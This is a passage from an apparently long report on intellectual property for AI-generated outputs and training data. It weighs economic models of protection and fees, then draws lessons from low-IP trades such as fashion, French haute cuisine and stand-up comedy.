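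A fee for training data leads to a much better model at full protection but a much worse one at φ = 0.2. At full protection, the fee of 0.2 gives people with a skill above 0.70 enough extra income to work by hand again, and the company recovers the money by charging each user about 0.025. At φ = 0.2, users earn too little from AI to cover the cost of the data, so the company buys none. A very high fee would have the same effect at any level of protection. Yang and Zhang therefore find that a moderate fee usually works best when data is scarce, and that free data suits weak protection for outputs while paid data suits strong protection.

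This matters for the United States, where outputs get thin protection and AI companies argue that training is "fair use", a legal exception that lets people use protected works without permission or payment. If the courts agree, Yang and Zhang advise a regulator who wants better models to keep the protection of AI outputs low. The courts have not settled on a clear rule. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes two rulings from 2025. One court accepted Anthropic's training on books it had bought but not on books from pirate sites. Another accepted Meta's training on pirated books but stressed that better evidence from the authors who sued could have changed the result.

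In Yang and Zhang's numerical examples, a regulator who can set both a fee and the level of protection for AI outputs combines a fee with fairly strong protection if it cares most about better models or total welfare. If it cares only about consumers, it picks the weakest protection available. The best fee changes a lot with the size of the market and the efficiency of training, but the best level of protection changes little.

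### How well the assumptions hold up

Yang and Zhang's approach works only if people can tell AI outputs from human work, since otherwise everyone would claim full protection. They point to labeling rules in China and California, penalties for fraud and better detection tools. But *The Authorship Conundrum Caused by GenAI Output* (2026), a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes distinguishing AI outputs from human work as practically impossible.

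Even moderately good detection may not be enough. Suppose that φ is 0.5, that everyone who uses AI passes the result off as their own, and that the authorities catch 30% of them but only reduce their protection to φ. AI users can then expect protection of 0.85 on average, and in the worked example only people with a skill above 0.94 still work by hand. Fines would deter some people from passing off AI work as their own. Without fines, a country whose law gives AI outputs weak protection could see much the same behavior as one that protects them strongly.

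The assumption that only human work improves a model is weaker still. Yang and Zhang base it on research in which models got worse when trained on AI outputs. They say their main results hold even if AI outputs help somewhat, as long as human work helps more, and they accept that user feedback can also improve models. Distillation shows that a strong model's outputs can be very good training data for a weaker one. If developers can improve their models with these outputs or with user feedback, a shortage of new human work matters less, and so does the main drawback of strong protection.

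Human work may also lose some of its value as training data. Dai and colleagues model creators who rely on AI more as it improves, which makes their work more alike. Training on this work then makes the AI worse, even though the work is new and comes from people. Yang and Zhang assume that every good human work is equally useful, so the gain from bringing people back to hand work could be smaller than the second table suggests.

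Assuming that the AI company makes no profit means that all the benefits of a better model go to its users. A company with market power could keep some of those benefits by charging more, and it could also pay less for data. In Yang and Zhang's model the regulator sets the fee, but a legal right to payment would more often lead to negotiation. Dai and colleagues find that a dominant AI company would then pay creators too little to get their best work, and would underpay the most original creators by the largest amount because it prefers representative data. They suggest an organization that bargains for all creators together, though they assume it has all the information it needs about them.

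Liang and Lu summarize a 2024 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who found that copyright in training data improves welfare for small models with identifiable sources. The effect on welfare is unclear for models trained on much of the web, because their developers cannot realistically negotiate licenses in advance.

### Protection based on a noisy signal

*Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output* (Döttling, Emery and Zhao, 2026) models a firm that chooses how much to rely on AI and how much on human talent when it invests in something new. The office that grants protection cannot observe how the firm made the work, so it relies on a noisy signal of the human contribution.

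When evidence of human contribution is unreliable, a firm may get protection for work that a machine did, or fail to get it for work that its own people did. Kim and Block (2026), in *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation*, give the example of an automated laboratory that proposes and runs experiments, learns from the results and finds a mutation that makes an enzyme twenty times as active. Its owner may be unable to prove what, if anything, a person invented. If people did contribute, firms can make the evidence more accurate by recording their contribution when it happens, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

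An example with numbers invented for this report shows how such a policy can end AI use. Suppose a new product would earn $100 million with an exclusive right and $40 million without one. It costs $60 million to develop with human researchers and $30 million with AI. If the office protected both versions, the firm would use AI and make a profit of $70 million, compared with $40 million using human researchers.

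Now suppose the office protects 90% of human inventions and, by mistake, 10% of AI inventions. With human researchers, the firm expects to earn $94 million and make a profit of $34 million. With AI, it expects to earn $46 million and make $16 million, so it hires the researchers. In general, the firm chooses people if

(h − a) × B > cost of people − cost of AI

where h and a are the chances of protection for human and AI inventions, and B is what the exclusive right adds to earnings. Here the left side is 0.8 × $60 million, or $48 million, and the right side is $30 million. If the office were less accurate and protected 70% of human inventions and 30% of AI ones, the left side would fall to $24 million and the firm would use AI.

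As AI gets cheaper, the policy has less influence on the firm's choice. In the example with the more accurate office, the firm switches to AI once its cost falls below $12 million, and after that the chance of protection no longer affects its choice. Protection may be unnecessary well before then, because at any cost below $40 million the AI version makes money without an exclusive right, so society would get the product anyway. Döttling and colleagues describe this as low AI costs "killing" the intellectual property system. An article in Lawfare makes the same point about a poem that costs about one cent to generate.

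When AI costs between $12 million and $40 million, the policy still makes the firm hire people, although the product no longer depends on it. Protection is then a subsidy for human work, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what society gains from having people involved. *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026), a research summary from Purdue's Daniels School of Business, mentions the joy of creativity, the dignity of work and the knowledge that spreads from people who take part. If AI costs $30 million in the example, using people costs $30 million more, so these benefits would have to be worth at least that much.

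### Protection as a certificate of human work

Yang and Zhang assume that consumers care only about how good a work is. Döttling and colleagues also consider consumers who value human work for its own sake but cannot recognize it. Suppose readers would pay $20 for a book by a person and $8 for one by an AI system. If half the books are by people and readers cannot tell which, they will pay the average, $14, for any book. If human authors need $15 a copy to make writing worthwhile, they will stop writing, and readers who guess this will pay only $8. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and the standard example is a used-car market in which buyers cannot spot the bad cars.

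Copyright could help by acting as a certificate. Suppose the office again protects 90% of human books and 10% of AI books, and readers can see which books have protection. Readers will now pay $18.80 for a protected book and $9.20 for an unprotected one. A human author will earn $17.84 on average, more than the $15 they need, even without counting the value of the exclusive right itself. These prices are invented too, but the mechanism is the one in the paper.

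The policy may help even if readers never see the decision on a particular book. If readers know that protection rewards human input, they expect books to contain more of it and will pay more for books in general. This gives publishers another reason to hire people, which makes the readers' expectation correct. Denying protection can also drive out firms that rely heavily on AI, but only if they need protection to make a profit. Very cheap AI would weaken this effect, because firms could still profit by selling large numbers of unprotected books.

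How much buyers will pay for human work is less certain. According to Purdue's Daniels School of Business, consumers consistently prefer human art, music and books even when they cannot tell them from AI work. Fortune (2026) reported that buyers on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, still favored human-made models about a year after the site began accepting AI ones. But many of those buyers are architects and game designers who may have found the human models better, and they don't need a certificate if they can judge quality themselves.

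Copyright is also an awkward way to certify human authorship. Most works get it automatically, so most buyers would have no official decision to check. Patent offices do examine applications, but few people choose a drug or a battery because a human invented it. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, discusses alternatives such as an industry scheme that tracks where works come from, and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading sellers. A label showing a work's origin could inform buyers without stopping anyone from copying the work, so it seems the better option if the only aim is to inform them.

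The Purdue summary predicts that copyright offices will strictly separate human and AI work, because people value human involvement in art, but suggests that patents could become obsolete as AI makes invention cheaper. The patent forecast seems too broad, since drug companies would still have to pay for clinical trials even if invention were cheap.

### What the models leave out

In Yang and Zhang's model, a good work is worth 1 to society whether or not others may copy it, and protection only changes how the creator and consumers split that value. The model leaves out people who go without a work because of its price and people who need permission to build on it. These are the main drawbacks of exclusive rights in Arrow's account and in Bessen and Maskin's, so the model probably makes strong protection look somewhat better than it is.

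Yang and Zhang also leave out some of the AI company's costs. The company starts with a working AI model that it got for free and buys only data, so if data is free too, improving the model costs nothing. Yang and Zhang therefore cannot say whether thin protection would discourage a developer from spending billions of dollars on chips and researchers. Döttling and colleagues study the firm that uses AI rather than the company that has to recover the cost of building it.

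Neither model includes the possibility that a rival copies the AI system itself. In the case with full protection and a fee of 0.2, the company bought human work, improved its AI system from 0.40 to 0.83, and charged each user about 0.025 to cover the cost. A rival that could reproduce the improved system from its answers would avoid that cost and could offer the same service for free. A company that expected this would not buy the human work, and its system would stay at 0.40. Even full protection for outputs would not stop a rival that generated the answers itself. The company could still recover its money if copying took long enough, or if the copy was clearly worse than the original.

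## Case studies: fashion

The outcome in Yang and Zhang's model depends heavily on how much of a work's value its maker can keep when others may copy it. American clothing firms have been free to copy each other's designs since 1941, and they still bring out thousands of new ones every season. Fashion is the best-known low-IP industry, one whose main creations have no legal protection or whose members rarely use the protection they have. Raustiala and Sprigman (2006), in *The Piracy Paradox*, put American clothing sales in 2004 at more than $173 billion, compared with about $56 billion a year for films and $12 billion for recorded music. The clothing figure overstates the value of design, because much of the price of a coat pays for cloth and sewing.

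### What American law protects

American copyright law classes a dress as a useful article. Copyright covers the decoration on a useful article only if the decoration could exist apart from the useful part. A jeweled appliqué on a sweater and a pattern printed on cloth pass this test, but the cut of a sleeve does not. Copyright protects the designer's sketch as a drawing, but a rival can copy the dress without the sketch by buying one and measuring its seams. In 2017 the Supreme Court decided that copyright could protect the stripes and chevrons on cheerleading uniforms, but left the shape of the uniforms free to copy.

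Design patents cover the look of a product, but only if it is truly new, and most clothes rework older designs. In 2006 applicants waited more than eighteen months on average, by which time most designs had gone out of fashion, and the patent office rejected about half of the applications.

Trademark law protects names and logos, and sometimes a pattern such as Burberry's plaid. It can also cover the look of a garment, but only if the public already associates that look with its maker. Chanel's collarless jacket with contrasting braid might qualify, but few other garments would. A shop can therefore sell an exact copy of a Prada dress under its own label, but not under Prada's.

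Congress could give fashion designs special protection, as it did for computer chip layouts in 1984, buildings in 1990 and boat hulls in 1998. Designers have long complained about copying. *Faster Fashion* (Raustiala and Sprigman, 2021) quotes an observer who wrote in 1916 that copies of expensive designs appeared within 48 hours, and that a firm's only defense was to bring out new designs faster than its competitors could copy them.

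In 1932 American designers set up the Fashion Originators' Guild as a private substitute for legal protection. The Guild registered sketches and organized boycotts of shops that sold copies. By 1936 its members sold more than 60% of women's garments priced above $10.75. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the boycotts broke antitrust law. According to Raustiala and Sprigman, members of Congress introduced seven bills to protect fashion designs between 2006 and 2012, but none became law.

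### The piracy paradox

Law professors Kal Raustiala and Christopher Sprigman argue that firms keep designing because copying does the industry little harm and may even help it, which they call the piracy paradox. They start from the idea that clothes are positional goods, whose value to the owner depends on who else has them. A handbag gains appeal when fashionable people begin to carry it and loses that appeal once everyone does.

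Copying makes a design lose its appeal to early adopters sooner. Cheap copies reach people who could not afford the original, and looser versions reach people who wanted something slightly different. The early adopters, who bought the design to stand out, then abandon it and buy something new. Raustiala and Sprigman call this induced obsolescence. Their example is the Ugg, an Australian sheepskin boot that was highly fashionable in 2003 and 2004, was widely copied, and had fallen out of favor with fashionable buyers by early 2005. Miuccia Prada described how designers respond to copying: "We let others copy us. And when they do, we drop it."

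The other half of the theory, called anchoring, concerns how buyers learn what is in fashion. When many firms copy and rework the same few ideas, shoppers can see that the style has changed and what they need to buy to keep up. In the spring and summer of 2005, for instance, dozens and perhaps hundreds of versions of a loose, tiered "bohemian" skirt reached the shops. If each firm had sold a different style instead, shoppers might not have seen the previous year's skirts as dated.

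Individual firms can still lose from copying, but most of them also copy others. Because a firm may be on either side of the next dispute, it has less reason to campaign for a ban on copying. Yves Saint Laurent won a case in France against Ralph Lauren in 1994 over a copied dress, nine years after a French court had fined Saint Laurent for copying a jacket.

Copying shortens the lead time, L, in the break-even condition from the economic theory, m × L + A ≥ F, but it also brings customers back sooner. The firm then has to pay the creation cost, F, for each new design. The piracy paradox therefore holds only if designs are cheap to create and early buyers pay well.

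### Evidence from America and Europe

Raustiala and Sprigman support their theory with industry history and a comparison between countries. They do not measure how copying affects a firm's sales or the number of new designs.

American fashion grew for more than sixty years without design protection, and designers lobbied little for most of that time. This shows that a clothing industry can prosper when copying is legal, but not that it produces more designs than it would with protection. For much of the period, American firms took their ideas from Paris, and French copyright covers fashion. The law professor Jeannie Suk said in Harvard Magazine's *Jeannie Suk Advocates Copyright Protection for Fashion Designers' Work* that Europe had designers and America had copyists. American designers have since become important originators, so this objection to the American evidence applies less to recent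 decades.

The comparison with Europe is more informative. A firm that registers a clothing design in the European Union can stop others from using it for up to 25 years, even if they created it independently. An unregistered design automatically gets three years of protection, but only against copying. Raustiala and Sprigman reasoned that firms would register their designs if protection mattered to them, so they searched the EU register for clothing designs entered between January 2004 and November 2005.

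A search of the European design register found 1,631 designs registered over 22 months, of which at most about 800 were fashion designs. The rest included T-shirts with logos, welders' bibs and soccer jerseys. Three firms, none of them a leading designer, made almost half of the registrations, and no major fashion house made any. The British register listed only 39 dresses. Copying was common in European shops, and lawsuits were rare.

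Raustiala and Sprigman call this a natural experiment, but it is a weak one. The same firms sell on both continents, so it is hard to tell whether either set of rules produces better results, as they accept. The EU had also adopted its system only in December 2001. A bigger problem is that firms may have skipped registration because the free three-year right already gave them all the protection they wanted, since a dress that sells for one season hardly needs the 25 years that registration offers.

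The shortage of lawsuits is harder to explain this way, although private settlements would not appear in court records. The comparison is fairly good evidence that design rights do not end copying, but weaker evidence that designers do not value them. The EU revised its design rules in 2024, mainly to cover digital designs and simplify registration, and kept both kinds of protection.

### The case against close copies

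In *The Law, Culture, and Economics of Fashion*, Scott Hemphill and Jeannie Suk (2009) agree that designers should be free to borrow from each other. Their main objection to the piracy paradox is that it conflates exact copies with new designs in the same trend. Buyers want to be part of a trend, which Hemphill and Suk call flocking, but also to look different from other people in it. A trend for floral prints needs many floral dresses, but they can all be different.

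Designers can also arrive at similar ideas without copying. They see the same films and news, use the same forecasting services and visit the same fabric fairs, where a salesman may tell them what a famous house has ordered. A ban on close copies would therefore leave trends largely intact.

Fast-fashion chains, which bring cheap versions of new styles to market within weeks, show that a firm can follow trends without making exact copies. According to Hemphill and Suk, Zara and H&M employed designers to adapt current styles, while Forever 21 often sold close copies. Between 2003 and 2008, Forever 21 was sued 53 times for copyright or trademark infringement, H&M twice and Zara never. Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of copying, because designers could sue only if they had a copyright or trademark claim, but the gap is very large.

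The 1916 complaint shows that fast copying is old, but Hemphill and Suk think its scale and cost have changed. By 2009 a manufacturer could work from an internet broadcast of a runway show and produce thousands of cheap copies in six weeks or less. It could also wait to see which designs sold and copy only those.

How much a copy hurts the original designer depends on whether its buyers would otherwise have bought the original. A Christian Dior dress that an actress wore to the Oscars cost an estimated $15,000 to $20,000, and the copies sold for $200 to $300, so hardly anyone would have been choosing between the two. The small firm Foley & Corinna was more exposed, because its floral dress sold for hundreds of dollars and Forever 21 sold a near-identical one for less. Some customers returned the original after seeing the copy. An accessories designer reported that monthly revenue fell from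 $50,000 to $10,000 after copies appeared. These are anecdotes, and other factors may have contributed to the fall in revenue, but they fit the pattern Hemphill and Suk expect.

Free copying also changes what people design. A firm with a famous logo can put it on the outside of a bag, and trademark law stops others from copying the logo. Other firms turn to embroidery, expensive materials or difficult workmanship. The shoemaker Stuart Weitzman reinforced heels with titanium, so that copies in a cheaper material would snap. Hemphill and Suk argue that this favors large luxury firms over new designers and draws effort away from the design itself.

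They also doubt that faster obsolescence is profitable. Suppose a shopper values being in fashion at $10 a month, and a dress costs $40 to design and make. If the dress stays in fashion for a year, the shopper pays up to $120 and the designer makes $80. If copying halves that time and the shopper expects this, the designer can sell two dresses a year at $60 each. They bring in the same $120 but cost $80 to produce, so the designer makes only $40. The designer gains only if the shopper doesn't expect the change and pays $120 for each dress, which raises the profit to $160.

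Hemphill and Suk think that many fashion buyers take a garment's short life into account. They add that if designers wanted faster obsolescence, they could ignore counterfeits or make clothes that fall apart, but they do neither. They propose a narrow copyright that would prohibit close copies but allow substantially different designs.

### Raustiala and Sprigman's answer

In their reply, *The Piracy Paradox Revisited*, Raustiala and Sprigman (2009) argue that people differ in how much they want to stand out. Most are content to follow a trend, while a few care a lot about being different, and those few drive demand for new designs. Seeing other people wear a close copy can send them looking for something new, just as seeing a looser imitation can. Raustiala and Sprigman also point out that nobody had shown whether buyers pay less for short-lived fashions. Some enthusiasts may enjoy rapid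 change and watching everyone else try to catch up.

Raustiala and Sprigman accept that copying hurts some designers but see no convincing evidence that it hurts the industry. They want such evidence before Congress changes a system under which the industry has grown for decades. They also doubt that a narrow right would stay narrow. By their account, the designers' trade association had already rejected a proposal to ban only near-exact copies because it wanted broader protection.

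On trends, Hemphill and Suk seem to have the better argument. The Ugg could have gone out of fashion because so many people wore the originals, or because people got bored. Raustiala and Sprigman's reply shows that close copies could speed up the cycle, but not that the industry needs them. Hemphill and Suk, in turn, have not shown that copying reduces the total amount of design. An industry can produce plenty of new designs while its smaller firms struggle, so evidence that fashion as a whole is thriving does not refute their point about newcomers. The lawsuit and registration counts also predate the rise of online sellers such as Shein.

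Barnett (2005), in *Shopping for Gucci on Canal Street*, offers another reason why copies may do little harm. Vendors on Canal Street in Manhattan sell imitation luxury handbags, most of them obviously inferior to the originals. These copies may advertise the real bag by showing how many people want it, and owners of the original can still stand out. Some buyers may then pay for the original. Raustiala and Sprigman answer that many copies are hard to tell from originals and that induced obsolescence does not require bad copies. A better copy ends the trend sooner in their theory but destroys the advertising effect in Barnett's.

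More new designs do not necessarily make buyers better off. Raustiala and Sprigman think faster change probably helps the fashion industry, but they take no position on whether consumers gain. Barnett suggests that policing counterfeits could be worthwhile if it reduces wasteful spending on status, even where designers do not need the extra incentive.

### Which AI outputs resemble clothes

Copying can bring customers back only if they lose interest in a product because other people have it. Some AI outputs lose their appeal this way. A player may pay for a generated costume for a game character because few others have it. An advertiser with a striking style of AI image will want a new one once competitors' posters look the same. Generated album covers and fabric patterns probably also lose some of their appeal as they spread. For such products, free copying may well encourage new work.

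But copying AI outputs is much faster than copying clothes. A clothing copyist needs a factory and usually some weeks, while anyone can copy an image file in seconds. Raustiala and Sprigman's theory depends on a short period in which early adopters can buy the original before copies are widespread, and they accept that copying could in principle become fast enough to do harm. The copy of an image is also identical to the original, which rules out the advertising effect Barnett describes. Copiers may still have to wait to see what becomes popular, and a new image costs far less to create than a new dress, so even a very short lead could sometimes be enough.

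A coding tool is different because it doesn't need to be exclusive to be useful. It fixes just as many bugs when a million other programmers use it, and a correct answer to a tax question stays correct when others have read it. Copying lowers the price of these products without making users tire of them, so the seller loses income and gains no extra sales in return. Raustiala and Sprigman note that some products, such as fax machines and operating systems, even gain value as more people use them.

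Raustiala and Sprigman compare copying in fashion to adding a new feature to a cell phone, since both persuade people to replace something that still works. A clothing firm gets this effect for free when others copy its designs, but a software company has to pay to develop new features. People usually replace an AI model because the new one works better.

Hemphill and Suk's concerns apply to AI more widely, because they do not depend on status. A rival can wait to see which AI-written app succeeds and then copy it, and small, little-known developers have the most to lose. Developers may respond by putting more effort into things that are hard to copy, such as private data or a service that runs on their own computers. The distinction between close copies and new work in the same trend resembles Bessen and Maskin's distinction between "knockoffs" and imitations that add something, but American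 copyright makes no such distinction for a picture generated entirely by AI.

Fashion offers little guidance about companies that train frontier models. *When Are IP Rights Necessary?* (Raustiala and Sprigman 2019), a review of research on unprotected trades, observes that informal rules against copying have mostly been found where innovation is fairly cheap, and may not be enough for drugs or blockbuster films. Fashion houses rely less on such rules, but their designs are also cheap to create. A firm can follow a copied dress with a new design next season, but a developer that loses the income from a model may still have billions of dollars in costs to recover.

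### What a trademark protects

Although competitors can copy their designs, fashion firms do have some legal protection. Raustiala and Sprigman call the industry "low-IP" but not "no-IP" because it depends heavily on trademarks. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies a product's seller. Its owner can stop competitors from using a confusingly similar sign, but not from selling the same product under a different one.

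Chanel can charge very high prices for a jacket that many firms copy, because no other firm may legally sell its version as a Chanel. Major fashion houses therefore spent money on protecting their brand names but made almost no effort to stop others from copying their designs. Dolce & Gabbana, for example, began putting holograms and threads that react to ultraviolet light into its labels in the late 1990s.

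AI companies and their customers can use trademarks in the same way. A trademark depends on whether buyers connect the sign with a particular seller, so even an AI-generated logo with no copyright can serve as one. A competitor may copy a studio's AI pictures but may not sell them under the studio's name. The name may matter a good deal for a coding tool, since buyers often cannot judge whether the code is secure. A trademark raises A in the break-even condition, the income that continues after copies arrive.

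Trademark protection helps a new company that nobody has heard of much less than an established one. Hemphill and Suk saw the same disadvantage for small designers. It also protects only the part of the price that customers pay for the name. If a rival offers equally good answers under its own brand at half the price, the original developer will keep the customers who trust it more but may lose many of the others, unless it has another way to keep them.

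## Case studies: restaurants and stand-up comedy

Chefs and stand-up comedians can rarely use the law to stop a rival from copying a dish or a joke. Instead, they punish copying through social norms, which are unwritten rules that members of a group enforce on each other. They also keep customers by selling an evening out, which is harder to copy than a recipe or a punchline.

### What the law does for a dish

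Copyright covers a cookbook's text and photographs but not the ingredients, quantities and methods, so anyone may use the recipes. New dishes rarely qualify for patents. A chef can keep a technique secret, but a skilled rival can often work out a dish by eating it. Many top chefs publish their recipes because cookbooks bring in money and fame. The law professor Christopher Buccafusco has argued that copyright could cover the finished dish, but courts have not extended it that far.

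### How French chefs protect their recipes

In *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, first published in 2008, Emmanuelle Fauchart and Eric von Hippel studied chefs whose restaurants appear in the Michelin guide. They interviewed ten chefs near Paris, seven of whom had Michelin stars, then mailed a questionnaire to 485 chefs in France and got 94 usable replies. These chefs have good reason to invent, because Michelin looks for new dishes and losing a star can cut a restaurant's sales by as much as half.

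The interviewees described three norms. A chef must not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, although creative variations are fine. A chef who learns a secret from a colleague must not pass it on without permission. Chefs must also credit a dish's creator. The first norm works somewhat like a patent or copyright, the second like a confidentiality agreement, and the third like an author's right to be named.

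Chefs who break these rules lose their colleagues' respect and their help. One interviewee said of exact copying, "we are very furious", and added that the copier would get no more information. When a former employee presented a famous chef's recipes on television without naming the chef, the chef wrote a letter of reproach and sent copies to colleagues.

The survey tested whether chefs act on these norms. About 90% of respondents had been asked for recipe information by a colleague at least once in the past year. Respondents described the last request they had granted and the last they had refused. They were more likely to have refused people they expected to copy the recipe exactly (p < 0.0035), withhold credit (p < 0.014) or pass the information on (p < 0.063). A p-value is the chance of finding a pattern at least this strong if no real link exists. The third result is only suggestive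 by the usual standard of 0.05.

The survey recorded what chefs expected of their colleagues, so it cannot show what those colleagues did. Some chefs may have refused to share a valuable recipe simply to protect it, though Fauchart and von Hippel argue that this still punishes likely offenders. Others may have decided that a person was untrustworthy only after turning them down. Only about a fifth of the chefs replied, and those who cared most about the norms may have been the most likely to reply. The study is good evidence that the norms exist, but it does not measure how much copying they prevent or how many dishes chefs would invent without them.

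Secrecy alone could not replace the chefs' norms. Half of the chefs said that colleagues would find at most a quarter of their recipes hard to reproduce without help. Chefs also gain from sharing. Of 68 who had answered a request, 22 expected the other chef to be more willing to help them in future, and only 4 expected the opposite. Chefs tend to publish their best recipes, and 80% agreed that doing so attracts customers. This depends on the credit norm, because a published recipe advertises its creator only if other people name the creator.

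Drawing on the same study and on Buccafusco's interviews with chefs, Raustiala and Sprigman's 2019 review of unprotected trades describes a looser rule, under which chefs may copy a dish freely if they acknowledge its originator. The New York chef David Chang, for example, credited a dish to Wylie Dufresne on the menu. The French chefs were stricter about exact copies but could not say precisely how different a variation had to be.

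Chefs can enforce these norms quickly. In March 2006 someone noticed that dishes pictured on the website of Interlude, a restaurant in Melbourne, looked identical to dishes at famous American restaurants, and posted the evidence on eGullet, an online forum for chefs and food enthusiasts. Interlude's chef, Robin Wickens, had interned at one of those restaurants, Alinea in Chicago. Wickens took the photographs down and said that people would always imitate and develop new techniques, but most forum members who replied were harshly critical. The discussion lasted five days, newspapers covered the story, and Wickens sent letters of apology to two of the American chefs.

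Wickens had a reputation among top chefs to lose. At less elite restaurants, Raustiala and Sprigman find that chefs copy much more and give less credit, as with the molten chocolate cake.

### Selling the experience

A customer in a fashionable bar may pay $15 for a cocktail that costs less than $2 to make. Raustiala and Sprigman quote a bartender who said that customers are really renting a bar stool. A rival can copy the drink at once, but copying the room, the staff and the atmosphere takes time and money. These complementary assets let a bar earn money from a new drink that everyone else is free to serve.

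Some industries have moved toward performance because of copying. Kate Darling's interviews with people in the online pornography business suggest that free copies led producers to make fewer feature films and more short, cheap scenes. Live webcam shows also grew, and recordings are a poor substitute for them because customers pay to interact with the performer. Recorded music has similarly moved toward concerts. Sprigman notes in *Some Positive Thoughts about IP's Negative Space* that Darling did not measure total output, so her work cannot rule out that it fell.

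An AI picture is more like the recipe than the restaurant, since a copy gives the buyer everything the original did. Its seller can still charge for related work, such as discussing what a client wants and making revisions. An AI service that answers follow-up questions is closer to the webcam show, because somebody else's saved conversation rarely answers a new question. This protects the service from people who copy individual answers, but much less from a rival that can build an equally good service, since it has nothing like a restaurant's dining room to keep customers loyal.

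### Who owns a joke

Copyright covers jokes, but Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, found no copyright lawsuits between rival comedians. Most comedians cannot afford one. Lawsuits are also hard to win, because a rival can keep the idea of a joke and change the words, or claim to have thought of it independently. Between 2004 and 2006, four comedians told versions of a joke about a wall to keep Mexicans out of the United States, each asking who was going to build it. The subject was in the news, so several people could have thought of the joke independently.

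Dotan Oliar and Christopher Sprigman held nineteen long telephone interviews with working comedians. They chose about half at random from a list on Comedy Central's website and found the rest through MySpace or personal contacts. They accept that the sample may not be representative, but the interviewees agreed on the main rules, which also matched what comedians had written elsewhere.

The most important rule is that a comedian must not perform another comedian's joke. The norms differ from copyright in several ways:

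| | Copyright | Comedians' norms |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | The wording | The wording and usually the idea |
| How long they last | Until 70 years after the author's death | Forever |
| One person supplies the premise and another the punchline | Both own the joke | The person with the premise owns it |
| Selling a joke | Requires a signed document | Requires only a spoken agreement |
| Two people think of the same joke | Each may use it | Often the first to tell it on television keeps it |

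Oliar and Sprigman think the rules are this simple because comedians have to enforce them without a court. If two people could own the same joke, comedians who heard both tell it would not know whether one had stolen it.

Up to ten comedians may share a bill, and they often watch each other. A comedian who suspects theft usually talks to the other comedian in private, and most disputes end there. If that fails, the victim may damage the other's reputation, refuse to appear on the same bill, and ask clubs not to hire them. Many of the agents who book acts are former comedians and dislike thieves too. One interviewee discovered that another comedian had performed ten minutes of the interviewee's act word for word at a club in Akron, Ohio. The interviewee told the club's owner and then its audience, and the copier never worked there again.

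Violence is rare. None of the interviewees had taken part in or seen any, but many had heard stories about it, and some sympathized with the attackers.

The penalties work poorly against a comedian who is more popular than the victim, because some club owners care more about selling tickets than about copying. Most audience members don't seem to care whether a joke is original. Some interviewees estimated that 10% to 20% do, and others thought that nobody does. Copying is more common on cruise ships and at corporate events, where other comedians are less likely to be watching.

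The norms can also punish the wrong person, since they provide no neutral judge or appeal. One comedian said that a single accusation had done great damage even though a tape proved the joke was the comedian's own. Because the norms cover ideas and never expire, they may restrict later comedians more than copyright does. Fauchart and von Hippel similarly warn of "norms-based fences" around information that looks free to use. A country with weak legal protection may therefore have less free copying than its laws suggest.

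### From shared jokes to personal ones

Comedians have not always objected to copying. In vaudeville, the variety theater of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, performers openly took each other's material. The comedian George Burns recalled that a theater in North Dakota posted a list of about 100 jokes that performers were not to use because the audience had already heard them. Performers copied the list and used the jokes at their next booking.

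From the 1930s to the 1960s, comedians mostly told strings of short, unrelated jokes on familiar themes such as marriage and mothers-in-law. Phyllis Diller could deliver twelve punchlines a minute and kept a file of more than 50,000 jokes, about half of them supplied by other writers. Rivals could copy a joke more easily than a performer's timing, so comedians put most of their effort into delivery.

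In the late 1950s and the 1960s, comedians such as Lenny Bruce and Mort Sahl began performing longer, more personal routines. Norms against joke theft developed over the same period. Comedians now put more work into original material and, according to Oliar and Sprigman, less into costumes, music and mimicry. Comedians also seem to buy fewer jokes, because a writer has to fit each one to a particular performer.

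Oliar and Sprigman conclude that protection affects the kind of work people make as well as the amount. In 2008 they saw some signs that the earlier system had produced too few original jokes. Sprigman later emphasized the change in kind, and wrote that comedians produced plenty of jokes before the norms were established. Neither publication includes a count of jokes, so the effect on the amount remains uncertain.

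Oliar and Sprigman think the norms and the new style reinforced each other, since a personal story is easier to recognize when stolen and harder for a thief to fit into another act. They do not claim that the norms caused the style. Censorship was also weakening, and the culture of the 1960s valued individuality. Madison replies in *Of Coase and Comics, or, The Comedy of Copyright* that any explanation should also consider the entertainment market, especially sales of comedy albums.

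The newer comedy may not be better for everyone. Audiences could retell the old jokes at dinner, but few people can retell a ten-minute monologue about somebody else's life. If AI outputs stay free to copy, their makers may likewise move toward work that is hard to reuse, such as pictures and programs made for one client. That could keep them in business but leave other people less to build on.

### When norms can replace law

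A norm discourages copying if

d × R > G

where d is the chance that other members of the trade notice, R is what the copier then loses, and G is what the copier gains. Suppose, with invented figures, that copying a dish saves a chef $5,000 in testing, that colleagues have a 50% chance of noticing, and that the chef would then lose $100,000 in future business. The expected loss is $50,000, so the chef does better to invent a dish.

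The chance of getting caught, d, depends on how visible copying is. The loss, R, is large if members know each other and need each other's good opinion. The gain, G, is small if new work takes little effort or money to create. The group must also be willing to punish copiers. Fauchart and von Hippel cite game theory research finding that a norm lasts only if people punish offenders who have not harmed them personally.

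A small community makes this easier, but it need not be tiny. The United States had perhaps 3,000 working comedians in 2008, and many of them would never meet. Oliar and Sprigman think that watching each other's acts and sharing news of theft mattered more than size. They also suggest that television and comedy clubs help explain when the norms arose. A thief who told a joke on television could spoil it for audiences across the country, which gave comedians more reason to object. From the 1970s, clubs put many comedians on the same bill, which made theft easier to notice.

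Innovation without intellectual property depends more on low costs than on the other conditions, which is why Raustiala and Sprigman doubt that it would work for drugs and blockbuster films. They also acknowledge that most of the trades in this research are small and artisanal, and that the evidence is too thin to support firm policy advice. Barnett (2008) also argues in *Sharing in the Shadow of Property* that markets can support innovation without intellectual property only under limited conditions.

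Dreyfuss (2010), in *Does IP Need IP?*, adds that such arrangements can be unstable, lead firms to protect themselves in wasteful ways, and exploit knowledge workers. Raustiala and Sprigman call these criticisms serious. Comedy's norms changed completely within a few decades, which supports the point about instability. Some arrangements in both case studies also look hard on the weaker party. A comedian who supplies a punchline gets no share in the joke, and one interviewee who bought jokes did not let the writers tell anyone which jokes were theirs.

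### Anonymous users of AI tools

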